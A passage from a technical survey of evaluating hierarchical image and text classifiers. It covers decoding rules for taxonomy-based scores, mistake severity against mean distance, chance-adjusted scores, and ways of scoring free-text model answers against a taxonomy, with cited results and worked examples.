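This limits what better decoding can do for a confident model. Karthik and colleagues note that modern networks are overconfident and give their top class a probability above 0.5 on many test images, where the rule changes nothing. The rule can still reorder the lower-ranked classes, which greatly reduced the average distance of the top few predictions from the truth, with very little loss of accuracy. The rule also needs reliable probabilities. Karthik and colleagues found that several networks trained to respect the hierarchy were badly miscalibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities did not match how often they were right.

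Under ancestor height, the best answer for photograph A would still be "sheepdog" even if vague answers were allowed, with an expected height of 1.5 against 1.8 for "dog". When the animal is a sheepdog, "dog" gets the same penalty as "poodle", so a system loses nothing by guessing a breed. More generally, no vague answer scores better under this score than a guess at any leaf below it.

### Why hierarchical F1 favours bolder answers

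For photograph B, the system assigns probabilities of 0.45 to sheepdog, 0.45 to poodle and 0.10 to Siamese. The majority rule selects "dog", which has a total probability of 0.90. The expected path distance is lower for "dog" (1.2) than for "sheepdog" (1.3), but hierarchical F1, with the root counted, is higher for "sheepdog" (0.838) than for "dog" (0.829).

The difference comes from what each score charges for an unsupported detail. This table shows the effect of answering "sheepdog" instead of "dog":

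| Truth | Change in path distance | Change in F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sheepdog | −1 | +0.143 |
| poodle | +1 | −0.107 |
| Siamese or Persian | +1 | −0.071 |
| any bird | +1 | −0.036 |

Under path distance, a right guess gains as much as a wrong one loses. Under F1, a right guess gains more than any wrong guess loses, and the loss shrinks as the truth gets further away, because the score was already low. If a system is sure that the animal is a dog, naming a breed raises its expected F1 once the breed's probability passes 3/7, or about 0.43. The example tree has only two breeds, so one of them always has a probability of at least 0.5. The system should therefore never answer "dog" there. With three equally likely breeds, each has a probability of only 1/3, so it should answer "dog".

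The two answers to photograph B differ a lot for a user, because "sheepdog" is false 55% of the time and "dog" only 10%, yet their expected F1 scores are 0.009 apart. An evaluator who cares about false answers could set β to 0.5. "Dog" then scores 0.906 and "sheepdog" stays at 0.838.

Plaud, Labeau and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification*, give a similar counterexample from text classification, where the usual practice is to assign every category with a probability above 0.5. In their small tree, this assigns a single category and has an expected F1 of 0.50. Adding a less probable category below it raises the expected F1 to 0.55. They also show that no fixed threshold works for F1, because the best threshold depends on each item's probabilities.

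F1 can score an answer that names several categories. For photograph B, "sheepdog or poodle" has an expected F1 of 0.844, higher than either single answer. So an evaluator who uses F1 also has to say whether such answers are allowed.

### Raising the threshold

A probability just above one half is a weak assurance, since it means only that the answer is more likely true than not. Cao, Feng and An (2024), in *Consistent Hierarchical Classification with A Generalized Metric*, therefore add a penalty for depth to the path distance:

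```
cost = path distance + c × depth(answer),   with c between 0 and 1
```

Each step down now adds an extra penalty of c, so the expected penalty changes by 1 + c − 2 × P(n). The step lowers the expected penalty only if P(n) is above (1 + c)/2, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 and the best answer for photograph A becomes "mammal". With c = 0.4, the threshold is 0.7 and the best answer is "animal".

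The depth penalty is equivalent to penalizing upward and downward links differently. Apart from a term that depends only on the truth, the formula adds 1 − c for each link up from the truth and 1 + c for each link down to the answer. If the penalty is u for an upward link and d for a downward link, moving the answer down to n lowers the expected penalty when P(n) exceeds d/(u + d). If d is twice u, the threshold is 2/3.

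If upward links cost more than downward ones, the threshold falls below one half. The simple rule can then fail, because two branches can both exceed the threshold and their expected costs have to be compared. With u = 2 and d = 1, the threshold is 1/3. In photograph A, the deepest node with probability above 1/3 is "barn owl", but its expected cost is 5.85, against 4.40 for "dog". This failure explains why Mekala and Gupta required downward links to cost at least as much as upward ones.

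The basic scoring-tree method of Lanus and colleagues has the same feature. A correct step down adds the link's weight to the reward and subtracts it from the penalty, while a wrong step only adds it to the penalty. A step therefore raises the expected score whenever its probability of being correct is above 1/3, whatever the weight. This encourages more guessing than path distance does, which may surprise evaluators who adopt the score to encourage caution.

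Cao and colleagues tested their penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they grouped into 20 broader classes. A depth of 2 means the system named one of the 100 classes, 1 means it named a broader class, and 0 means it gave only the root. The results are averages over five runs of their best training method.

| c | Threshold | Average depth of answers | Answers that were false |
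| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 16.76% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.66 | 11.45% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 8.45% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 6.11% |

With the same thresholds, an ordinary classifier's false answers fell from 17.34% to 7.42%, and its average depth fell from 1.81 to 1.43. So most of the reduction in false answers came from the decision rule. The special training helped at every setting, but only a little.

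### Best answers for other scores

Most other scores have no single threshold. Testing every node against every possible truth always works, but it is slow for large trees. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a shortcut for scores that meet two conditions. If the truth is "guitar", the penalty for "musical instrument" must be smaller than the penalty for "piano", and also smaller than the penalty for "object". Path distance meets both conditions. Ancestor height fails the first because it gives "musical instrument" and "piano" the same penalty.

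For any score that meets the conditions, they calculate two thresholds for each node. If the node's probability is below the lower threshold, it can't be the best answer. If its probability is above the upper threshold, its parent can't be the best answer. Under path distance, both thresholds are one half, so only one candidate remains unless there is a tie. Under other scores, a few candidates remain, and the program compares their expected costs directly. They extended the method to Wu–Palmer similarity, which slightly violates one of the conditions when the root has depth 0. On average, the method was 60 times faster than testing every node.

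Finding the best answer is harder when it can name several categories, because the number of possible sets doubles with each node added to the tree. Even the example tree has 32,768 sets. Their second algorithm finds the best set for hierarchical F1, for any β, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

These rules are optimal only if the probabilities are right, and a real model's probabilities are estimates. Plaud and colleagues therefore tested the rules on image classifiers with two hierarchies, one of 608 ImageNet classes in a tree 12 levels deep and one of 1,010 species in a tree 7 levels deep. They compared each optimal rule with about eight common alternatives on six scores. The average improvement over the alternatives was between 1% and 5% for five of the scores and about 10% for path distance.

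The table gives the average path distance for some of the ImageNet models. (The paper labels these figures "mistake severity", but they must include the correct answers as zeros, because a wrong leaf is always at least 2 links from the true one.)

| Model | Majority rule | Most probable leaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2.12 | 2.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.87 | 0.92 |
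| ConvNeXt | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| EfficientNet | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The weaker models gained most from the theoretically optimal majority rule. For ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, returning the most probable leaf was slightly better, probably because these two models' probabilities are lower than their real success rates, so the majority rule gives vaguer answers more often than it should. The paper's claim that the optimal rule is always advantageous is therefore a little too strong, though it holds for the other seven pretrained models on this score.

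The small gains are unsurprising because every sensible rule gives the same answer when a model is nearly certain. To make the models less certain, Plaud and colleagues blurred the test images in steps. As a photograph of a golden retriever became blurrier, the optimal rule for F1 changed its answer from "golden retriever" to "hunting dog", which is still correct. The majority rule ended at "carnivore". The most-probable-leaf rule kept naming specific classes and was wrong at the two strongest levels of blur. Across models, the advantage of the optimal rules for F1 and path distance grew with the blur. For Wu–Palmer similarity and its information-based version, the advantage shrank at first and grew only under heavier blur.

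The choice of decoding matters most for hard or ambiguous items, such as a poor photograph of a rare species. On easy test sets, a mismatch between decoding and score may go unnoticed.

### Hedging at a chosen accuracy

Sometimes a user can't say how serious each error is but knows how often answers must be true. For example, a field guide app might need 95% of its identifications to be true, with as much detail as that target allows.

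*Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) describes an image classifier that chooses how general to be, giving up detail when it is uncertain. According to *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (Iqbal, 2019), the algorithm takes the leaf probabilities, the taxonomy and a required accuracy, and selects a level of the taxonomy for each image. A vague answer counts as accurate if it is true, so without a reward for detail the algorithm would always return the root.

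The reward is information content with all leaves taken as equally common, which in the example tree is the same as depth. The algorithm picks the node with the highest value of:

```
(information content + λ) × probability
```

λ is a number that the algorithm tunes on a separate set of labelled images until the answers reach the required accuracy. For photograph A with λ = 0, "dog" scores 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 and narrowly beats "barn owl", with 3 × 0.35 = 1.05. A larger λ makes being true more important relative to detail. Once λ passes about 2.4, the best answer jumps straight from "dog" to "animal", without stopping at "mammal".

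The guarantee covers the average over many images, not each one. An app that meets a 95% target could still be wrong much more often on mushrooms if most of its test images were birds.

### Comparing systems over all thresholds

A single score for a hedging system depends on how cautious its settings are. Two equally capable systems may give different answers, such as "dog" and "sheepdog", because one is set to be more cautious.

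Valmadre (2022), in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points*, avoids this by testing each system at every possible threshold. The system returns the most informative node whose probability exceeds the threshold. Photograph A gives these answers:

| Threshold | Answer | Chance that it is true | Expected recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | barn owl | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | dog | 0.55 | 0.40 |
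| 0.6 | mammal | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | animal | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Recall here is the information content of the lowest common ancestor divided by that of the true class. Averaging over a test set at each threshold gives a curve that runs from specific but often false answers to vague but nearly always true ones. A system whose curve is above another's throughout is better for any user, but if the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much detail the user needs.

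Valmadre used these curves to compare ways of training image classifiers, including on 10,000 species. Some classifiers work from the top down, choosing first between broad classes and then between their children. A plain classifier that ignored the hierarchy in training, and got the probability of a broad class by adding up those of its leaves, was more accurate than the top-down ones at every threshold. He suggests that broad classes are too varied to learn directly. His evidence is that classifiers tested on broad classes were more accurate when trained on finer ones. The top-down classifiers did relatively well only on species absent from the training data.

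Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, draw similar curves for systems that may become vaguer when uncertain, plotting risk against coverage.

For text, Plaud, Labeau and colleagues plot hierarchical precision against hierarchical recall at all thresholds and report the area under the curve. They compared this area with ordinary F1 at a threshold of 0.5 on four collections of documents. On BGC, a collection of book blurbs with 146 categories, the model HBGL had the best F1 averaged over categories (65.9, against 62.3 for a simple baseline that ignores the hierarchy) but the smallest area (88.1, against the baseline's 90.3). On a Reuters news collection, HBGL again had the best ordinary F1 and the baseline had the largest area, though by a margin small enough to be noise.

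The area doesn't depend on a single arbitrary threshold, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A hospital that needs true answers 99% of the time should look at the part of the curve that meets that requirement, where the system with the larger total area may be worse.

### Models that output only text

All these methods need a probability for every leaf. A language model or vision-language model that only writes an answer doesn't provide these probabilities, so the evaluator can't plot a curve or change the decoding afterwards to make the answer more or less specific.

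Suppose two models have the same probabilities for photograph A, but one writes "barn owl" and the other writes "dog". Their expected path distances are 3.9 and 2.6, and their expected exact-match scores are 0.35 and 0. Each score would show a clear winner, "dog" by path distance and "barn owl" by exact match, though the models are equally good at recognising animals and differ only in their interpretation of what kind of answer was wanted.

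The prompt therefore has to say whether general answers are allowed and how the evaluator will score them. "What is in this picture?" does neither. The results above show what a suitable instruction would contain for each score:

| Score | Instruction that matches it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact match on leaves | Name the most likely breed or species, even if unsure. General answers score zero. |
| Path distance | Name the most specific category that is more likely than not to be right. |
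| Path distance with c = 0.8 | Name the most specific category that is at least 90% likely to be right. |
| Hierarchical F1 | General answers get partial credit. (The prompt should give the formula, and say whether the root counts and whether the answer may name several categories.) |

No short rule describes the best answer under F1. This is a practical reason to prefer path distance for models that answer in text, even where F1 is a reasonable way to grade the answers. Experiments are needed to test whether a model follows an instruction based on the path-distance rule, and whether it can judge what is "more likely than not".

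An evaluator could instead ask the model for a probability for each of several candidate leaves, then pick the answer using the best rule for the chosen score. This separates the model's knowledge from the caution of its answers, but it requires accurate probabilities and is impractical for a taxonomy with thousands of leaves. If the evaluator can do neither, it helps to report how often the answers were true and how specific they were, since a single graded score would hide that difference between the two models.

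## Graded averages compared with accuracy

Evaluators commonly average taxonomy distance over a test set in one of two ways, and the two averages can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders. Some published improvements in image classification depend on which average the researchers used.

### Averaging over all items or over errors

Mean distance is the average over every test item, counting correct answers as zero. Mistake severity is the average over the wrong answers only. Most of the research below uses ancestor height as the distance. In the example tree, this height is 1 for a sibling error and 3 for an error that crosses from mammals to birds.

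Suppose model A labels 100 photographs and makes 20 errors, all at height 3. Model B makes the same 20 errors and 20 more at height 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Total distance | 60 | 80 |
| Mean distance | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mistake severity | 3.0 | 2.0 |

B gets nothing right that A gets wrong, yet B has the better severity. The two averages are linked by a simple formula:

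```
mean distance = error rate × mistake severity
```

B's 20 mild errors double its error rate but lower its severity, the average distance per error. Karthik and colleagues note that extra errors lower severity whenever their average distance is below that of the existing errors. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a model that gets every image wrong, but always chooses a related class such as oak for maple, has better severity than a model whose only error is calling a maple a rocket.

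Mean distance avoids this problem, because an extra error always adds to the total. But Garg, Sani and Anand object in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) that every correct answer adds a zero to the average, so it favours models that make few errors and gives little information about how bad the errors are. *Hier-COS* (2025) repeats the objection. Mean distance can rank a less accurate model higher. A model that makes 25 sibling errors per 100 items scores 0.25, which is better than the 0.30 of a model that makes 10 errors at height 3. In practice mean distance and accuracy usually agree, because error rates vary more than severities. When Garg and colleagues trained a network in ten different ways on one set of photographs, the severities ranged only from 6.60 to 7.05, while the error rates ranged from 30.5% to 39.7%.

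The shape of that tree partly explains the narrow range. For most of its 608 classes, the closest ancestor shared with another class is more than one level up, so even the mildest error has a substantial height. For the same reason, severities from different trees aren't comparable. The same kind of network had a severity of about 7 on this tree and 2.4 on a tree of species.

### Training networks to make milder mistakes

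Bertinetto and colleagues tested whether training could make a network's mistakes less severe. They used photographs from tieredImageNet-H, which has 608 ImageNet classes in a tree of height 13, and iNaturalist 2019, which has 1,010 species in a biological taxonomy.

Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss does not depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Bertinetto and colleagues tried two changes.

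The first, hierarchical cross-entropy, splits the probability of a class into steps down the tree. For a sheepdog, the steps are the probability of Mammal, of Dog given Mammal, and of Sheepdog given Dog. Each step has its own loss, and deeper steps have less weight, so mistakes near the root count more. When the parameter α is 0.5, each step has 0.61 times the weight of the one above.

The second method, soft labels, trains the network toward a distribution that gives some probability to nearby classes, instead of a probability of 1 to the true class. On the example tree, with the method's parameter β set to 5, the target for a sheepdog would be 0.78 for sheepdog, 0.15 for poodle, 0.03 for each cat and 0.005 for each bird. A larger β concentrates more of the target on the true class.

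| Photographs | Training | Error rate | Mean distance | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tieredImageNet-H | ordinary | 31.6% | 2.20 | 6.97 |
| tieredImageNet-H | hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 2.45 | 6.58 |
| tieredImageNet-H | soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 2.47 | 6.62 |
| iNaturalist | ordinary | 44.0% | 1.07 | 2.43 |
| iNaturalist | soft labels, β = 30 | 44.0% | 1.03 | 2.35 |
| iNaturalist | hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 1.13 | 2.16 |
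| iNaturalist | soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 1.16 | 2.10 |

The settings that reduced severity most also raised the error rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. Bertinetto and colleagues saw this as an inherent tension between accuracy and making less severe mistakes. But mean distance got worse at all those settings, and across all the methods it rose almost linearly with the error rate. Only two mild settings on iNaturalist, soft labels with β at 30 and hierarchical training with α at 0.1, reduced severity without lowering accuracy.

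Karthik and colleagues retrained the same methods and counted the mistakes at each height. At the settings with the best severity, the networks made about as many severe mistakes as the ordinary network and many more mild ones, as model B does. When Karthik and colleagues averaged distance over all the images instead of only the mistakes, the methods that had looked best had the worst distances, and ordinary training was close to the best. The gain from soft labels on iNaturalist, which had seemed to come without a loss of accuracy, also disappeared. With a better way of cropping the images, ordinary training reached 59.6% accuracy and a mean distance of 0.96, compared with 58.2% and 0.98 for soft labels with β at 30.

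Added mild mistakes are only part of the explanation. In Bertinetto's iNaturalist results, the model trained hierarchically with α at 0.5 made 8 more errors per 100 images, but the total distance rose by only about 6. Each error adds at least 1 to that total, so it would have risen by at least 8 if the old errors had all stayed the same. Some of them must have become milder or disappeared.

Karthik and colleagues recommend choosing the leaf with the lowest expected distance. This rule mainly improves the ranking of the alternatives. When Garg and colleagues tested it on iNaturalist, the average distance between the five top-ranked species and the true species fell from 1.97 to 1.32, while the error rate stayed at about 36.5%. This would help someone who chooses from a shortlist, such as a naturalist checking an app's suggestions.

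### Counting errors level by level

Garg and colleagues compared the earlier methods with a new one of their own, which trains a classifier at every level of the tree and pushes the classifiers to agree. They tuned each method and averaged over three training runs. These are some of the results for the 40,737 test images from iNaturalist:

| Training | Errors | Total distance | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
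| ordinary | 14,846 | 35,458 | 2.39 |
| soft labels, β = 4 | 30,432 | 55,241 | 1.82 |
| Garg and colleagues' method | 14,859 | 33,732 | 2.28 |

The soft-label network has the lowest severity but misclassifies three quarters of the images. Garg and colleagues' method makes as many errors as ordinary training, but the total distance of those errors is 5% lower. This small improvement doesn't extend to tieredImageNet-H, where the severities were 7.03 and 7.05. *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (2023) also found that all the earlier methods it compared, except Garg's, reduced severity at the expense of accuracy.

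Reporting accuracy at each level of the tree also shows where the errors lie. An answer is correct at a level if it and the truth have the same ancestor there, so a poodle mistaken for a sheepdog is wrong at the breed level but right at the level of Dog and Cat. If all the leaves are equally deep, an error at height 3 is wrong at exactly three levels, so the mean ancestor height is the sum of the error rates at all the levels. Model A has an error rate of 20% at each of the example tree's three levels, for a sum of 0.6. Model B's rates are 20%, 20% and 40%, for a sum of 0.8.

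The iNaturalist tree has seven levels below the root. This table gives the accuracy at four of them:

| Training | Broadest level | Fourth level | Level above species | Species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 97.5% | 88.3% | 85.2% | 63.6% |
| soft labels, β = 4 | 97.9% | 85.5% | 80.9% | 25.3% |
| Garg and colleagues' method | 98.0% | 89.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |

The soft-label network is slightly better than the ordinary one at the broadest level and worse at the other three, but its severity of 1.82 doesn't show this.

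A less accurate system can also get a higher graded score when severity plays no part. Wu and colleagues trained a program to sort encyclopedia articles into 1,298 groups of fish, with one training article per group. Training on their hierarchical score instead of cross-entropy raised the average score over all articles from 0.27 to 0.38. Accuracy rose from 38% to 60% for the broadest groups but fell from 26% to 22% one level above the finest, and from 6.5% to 1.4% for the finest. Their score gives the most weight to the top of the tree, so the gain there outweighed the losses below. The program trained on the hierarchical score is the better choice for someone who needs only the broad group, but the average alone doesn't show that.

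Training with a hierarchical loss helped only sometimes. On 200,000 Reuters stories, ordinary training was better at every level. Wu and colleagues concluded that, for now, such a loss is more useful for measuring classifiers than for training them.

### The score of a blind guess

A graded score gives some credit to answers that ignore the photograph. If the eight leaves of the example tree are equally common, these strategies earn:

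| Strategy | Exact match | F1, root counted | F1, root left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a random leaf | 0.125 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| always "mammal" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| always "animal" | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

A hierarchical F1 of 0.50 may look halfway to perfect, but a system can get it without looking at a single photograph. The usual correction rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

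```
adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)
```

Correcting for a chance level of 0.50 turns a mean F1 of 0.70 into 0.40 and makes scores below chance negative. In a long flat list of categories, a random guess already gets an F1 of about 0.50. The correction removes that credit, so the adjusted score is about equal to accuracy.

If an evaluator uses one chance level for the whole test set, adjusting for chance can't change the order of the systems. The adjustment matters for comparisons between different trees, levels or test sets. Rayeed and colleagues found that vision-language models had an average accuracy of 0.725 at naming an organism's phylum and 0.545 at naming its class, one rank down. Half the images showed chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so always answering "Chordata" scores 0.50, while always giving the most common class scores only 0.10. After adjustment,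 the models score 0.45 for phylum and 0.49 for class, so they did slightly better on class.

This example uses the best constant answer as the chance level instead of a random guess. This is stricter whenever some categories are much more common than others. It is also better for the example tree, where always answering "mammal" scores higher than guessing a leaf at random.

Rayeed and colleagues also adjust graded scores question by question in a test on bird features. In one example the true wing colour is blue, and the wrong options are purple, green and yellow, whose similarities to blue are 0.498, 0.134 and 0.053. They use the average of these three, 0.228, as the chance level. This gives "purple" an adjusted score of 0.35 and "green" −0.12. But random guessing would sometimes pick blue, so its average adjusted score would be 0.25 with these four options, not the intended 0, and 0.33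 with three options. The chance level should include the correct option, or the adjustment will favour questions with fewer options.

### The case for exact match

Exact match needs only a list of categories, while a graded score also needs a tree, and the choice of tree affects the score. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the iNaturalist hierarchy and trained networks on the shuffled version, the networks' distances on the shuffled tree were far worse than those on the real one. Accuracy also depends on the choice of categories. Model B's accuracy is 60% if the list consists of breeds and species and 80% if it stops one level higher, though its answers are the same. If an evaluator publishes the tree with the answers, anyone who prefers a different tree can use it to rescore the answers.

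Graded scores can also require an evaluator to choose settings, such as whether to count the root, how to weight precision against recall and how much to penalize each link. These choices can change which system scores higher, as they did for the cautious and aggressive classifiers that Lanus and colleagues invented. This is a good reason to fix the settings before seeing any results, but a weaker reason to avoid graded scores altogether, because path distance and accuracy at each level have no settings beyond the tree. Exact match has no settings because it gives every error the same penalty.

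A more serious objection, supported by the history of mistake severity, is that graded scores are easier to inflate than accuracy. A system can sometimes improve a graded score by adding mild errors or giving vague answers, neither of which raises its accuracy. Averaging over all items and subtracting the chance level prevents much of this inflation, though a system can still gain by fitting its answers to the score. Accuracy can also be inflated, as the chordates show, and it depends on the form of the question. In Rayeed and colleagues' test, the models gave the correct common name for 3.9% of organisms when they had to write it and 64.5% when they chose from four options.

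Sometimes only the exact category is useful. A robot that fetches medicines in a pharmacy shouldn't get credit for bringing a related drug. Exact match is the right score for that task, and a graded score would mislead. But the same classifications often serve people who need different levels of detail. A biologist counting a rare species of bear needs the species, while a campsite warden only needs to know that the animal is a bear.

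Graded scores and accuracy can rank systems differently when the systems have learned in different ways. The argument that graded scores add little because the two rankings are nearly the same relies on comparisons of systems that had learned in similar ways. The rankings nearly matched in the early ImageNet contests and roughly matched in the single-label text challenges. Bertinetto and colleagues also found a near-straight line between mean distance and the error rate.

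### Severity as a predictor of performance on unfamiliar images

*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) tested 75 models. Thirty-six had learned from ImageNet's class labels, and 39 were vision-language models, which had learned with the help of text such as image captions. It scored every model on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on five other test sets with the same kinds of objects, to find out whether accuracy or the graded average on ImageNet better predicted accuracy on the other sets.

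They measured distance by information content and averaged it over the errors, so theirs is a form of mistake severity. The table gives the strength of the linear correlation with accuracy on each set, ignoring its sign:

| Test set | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs collected in a similar way) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.28 | 0.90 |
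| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions) | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an ImageNet model got wrong) | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Accuracy predicts performance better on photographs like the original ones, and severity predicts it much better on the rest. Shi and colleagues explain that mild mistakes suggest a model has learned features that carry over to new images. For example, a model that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will sometimes confuse them with flamingos. One that relies on the grass in the background may confuse them with lions, and it will fail on a drawing that has no grass.

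However, much of the correlation may come from the gap between the two kinds of model. The vision-language models tended to have lower ImageNet accuracy but did better on the unfamiliar images. Within each kind, ImageNet accuracy already predicted performance well on most of the sets. Almost any measure that separated the two kinds would therefore correlate well across all 75 models.

The result also depends on the average. Multiplying severity by the error rate gives the mean distance, and for four models that Shi and colleagues list, the two point in different directions:

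| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Severity | Mean distance | ObjectNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 (class labels) | 69.8% | 6.64 | 2.01 | 27.2% |
| ResNet-50 (class labels) | 73.3% | 6.54 | 1.75 | 31.6% |
| CLIP RN50 (vision-language) | 57.9% | 6.33 | 2.66 | 39.8% |
| CLIP RN50x4 (vision-language) | 64.1% | 6.17 | 2.21 | 50.4% |

Severity ranks the four models in the same order as their ObjectNet accuracy. Mean distance ranks them in the same order as their ImageNet accuracy, with the two vision-language models last. So severity is misleading for choosing the better classifier on a given test set, but it helps to predict performance elsewhere. Both can be true because severity describes the kind of mistakes a model makes and isn't meant here to measure how useful its answers are.

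Severity serves this purpose only if researchers do not train the models to lower it. Shi and colleagues concede that a model that always picked the nearest wrong class would have low severity and no correct answers. The soft-label network that got three quarters of its species wrong comes close to this. Shi and colleagues also expect severity to discriminate less well on datasets with few classes.

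Severity still correlated strongly with accuracy when Shi and colleagues replaced WordNet with other trees. They built 75 trees, each by grouping classes that one of the models represented similarly. With these trees, the correlation between severity and ObjectNet accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.96 for WordNet. For accuracy on drawings, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.90.

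The researchers then retrained the final layer of six networks using soft labels based on WordNet and blended it with an ordinary final layer. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose slightly for all six. On ImageNet-R it rose by 6.0 percentage points for a ResNet-50 but by only 1.0 to 1.9 points for the others. Compared with the correlations, this experiment is better evidence that a taxonomy can help a model with unfamiliar images, because the researchers changed the training and measured the result.

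### What to report side by side

Adding more graded averages doesn't separate the number of errors from their size. *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports five graded measures for ImageNet photographs, including path distance and hierarchical precision and recall. All five compare the same two routes through WordNet, and none of them alone separates the two quantities. Garg and colleagues separate them with two numbers, total distance and error count.

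A useful report on a classifier that answers with leaves would include:

- accuracy, with the accuracy of the best constant answer;
- mean distance over all items, with the tree, the type of distance and the score of a blind guess;
- accuracy at each level of the tree, which shows where the errors lie;
- mistake severity, if at all, only next to the number of errors;
- the spread over several training runs, when comparing training methods, because the differences in severity are often as small as the 0.02 that separated Garg's method from ordinary training on tieredImageNet-H.

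If the system can also give vague answers, the evaluation should include hierarchical precision and recall as separate figures, because a distance can't distinguish a vague answer from a false one.

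## Scoring free-text answers against a taxonomy

The graded measures compare two nodes, but a model that answers in words returns a string such as "some kind of wading bird". The evaluator has to decide which category the string names before computing a distance. That step can fail even when the model was right, and the score then mixes the evaluator's errors with the model's. The evaluator can avoid the step by making the model pick from a list. Otherwise, the evaluator can match words, measure how similar the answer is to the category names, or have a second language model judge the answer.

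### Choosing from a list

*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses four-choice questions, because a free-text answer can be almost any string and an open question leaves unclear how specific the answer should be. The three wrong options are the labels at the correct answer's taxonomy level that an image-and-text model rates closest to the photograph.

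A model's multiple-choice score depends largely on the wrong options. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 625 ImageNet photographs. It chose correctly 99.6% of the time against three random wrong options, and 90.7% of the time when the wrong options were classes that a strong image classifier tends to confuse with the true one. When the prompt listed all 1,000 class names, its accuracy was 74.7%. A list of only leaf classes also rules out broader answers, so a model that would have written "bird" has to guess a species.

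Models given a list of class names sometimes answer with something that isn't on it. Kisel and colleagues measured how often this happened on 31,250 photographs, and tried replacing each off-list answer with the class name that had the nearest embedding (a vector that represents a text's meaning). They also removed the list and mapped the models' free-text answers to class names in the same way.

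| Model | Answers off the list | Accuracy, off-list answers wrong | Accuracy, off-list answers mapped | Accuracy, free text mapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

LLaVA-OneVision scores 21 points below InternVL3.5 under the strict rule but 3 points above it in free text. An earlier study found that models always did worse without a list of classes. Kisel and colleagues attribute that result to the study's method of mapping answers to classes, which searched the answers for the class names.

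### Matching words and measuring similarity

Searching for the true name inside the answer is cheap and strict. It rejects "sofa" for a couch and "labrador" for the label "labrador dog", yet it accepts "trash can" for a can. These examples come from Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, who scored 13 models with this method and three others. One was a small language model that judged each answer right or wrong. The other two measured embedding similarity, for the whole answer and for its closest phrase. The methods disagree sharply on photographs of cars and aircraft:

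| Model | True name in answer | Language-model judge | Similarity, whole answer | Similarity, closest phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 62.3 |

LLaVA-OneVision ranks first of the 13 models when the judge scores the answers and last when they are scored by closest phrase. The judge accepted vague answers, such as "food" for a Caesar salad, and rejected "pasta salad", which is closer but wrong.

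Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested whether text similarity could substitute for taxonomic closeness. On two taxonomies, they correlated hierarchical precision and recall with ten measures, from exact match and counts of shared words to embeddings and textual entailment (whether one statement implies another). They concluded that existing measures capture taxonomic similarity poorly.

Word overlap between an answer and a label depends on how things were named. "Sea lion" contains "lion" but isn't one, and "poodle" has no word in common with "dog". Embedding similarity is symmetric, so it can't distinguish an answer that is too general from one that is too specific. Entailment has a direction, but it can't rank wrong answers by how close they are. If the label is "beagle", neither "poodle" nor "barn owl" entails it, although "poodle" is much closer.

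### A language model as judge

Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, do without a taxonomy. A 72-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reads the true label and the answer and returns one of six grades. The examples come from its instructions:

| Grade | Example | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | "Blue-winged Warbler" for a golden-winged warbler | none |
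| abstain | "I don't know" | 1 |
| generic | "dog" for a samoyed | 2 |
| less specific | "Warbler" for a golden-winged warbler | 3 |
| specific | "Panthera leo" for a lion | 4 |
| more specific | "samoyed" for a dog | 4 |

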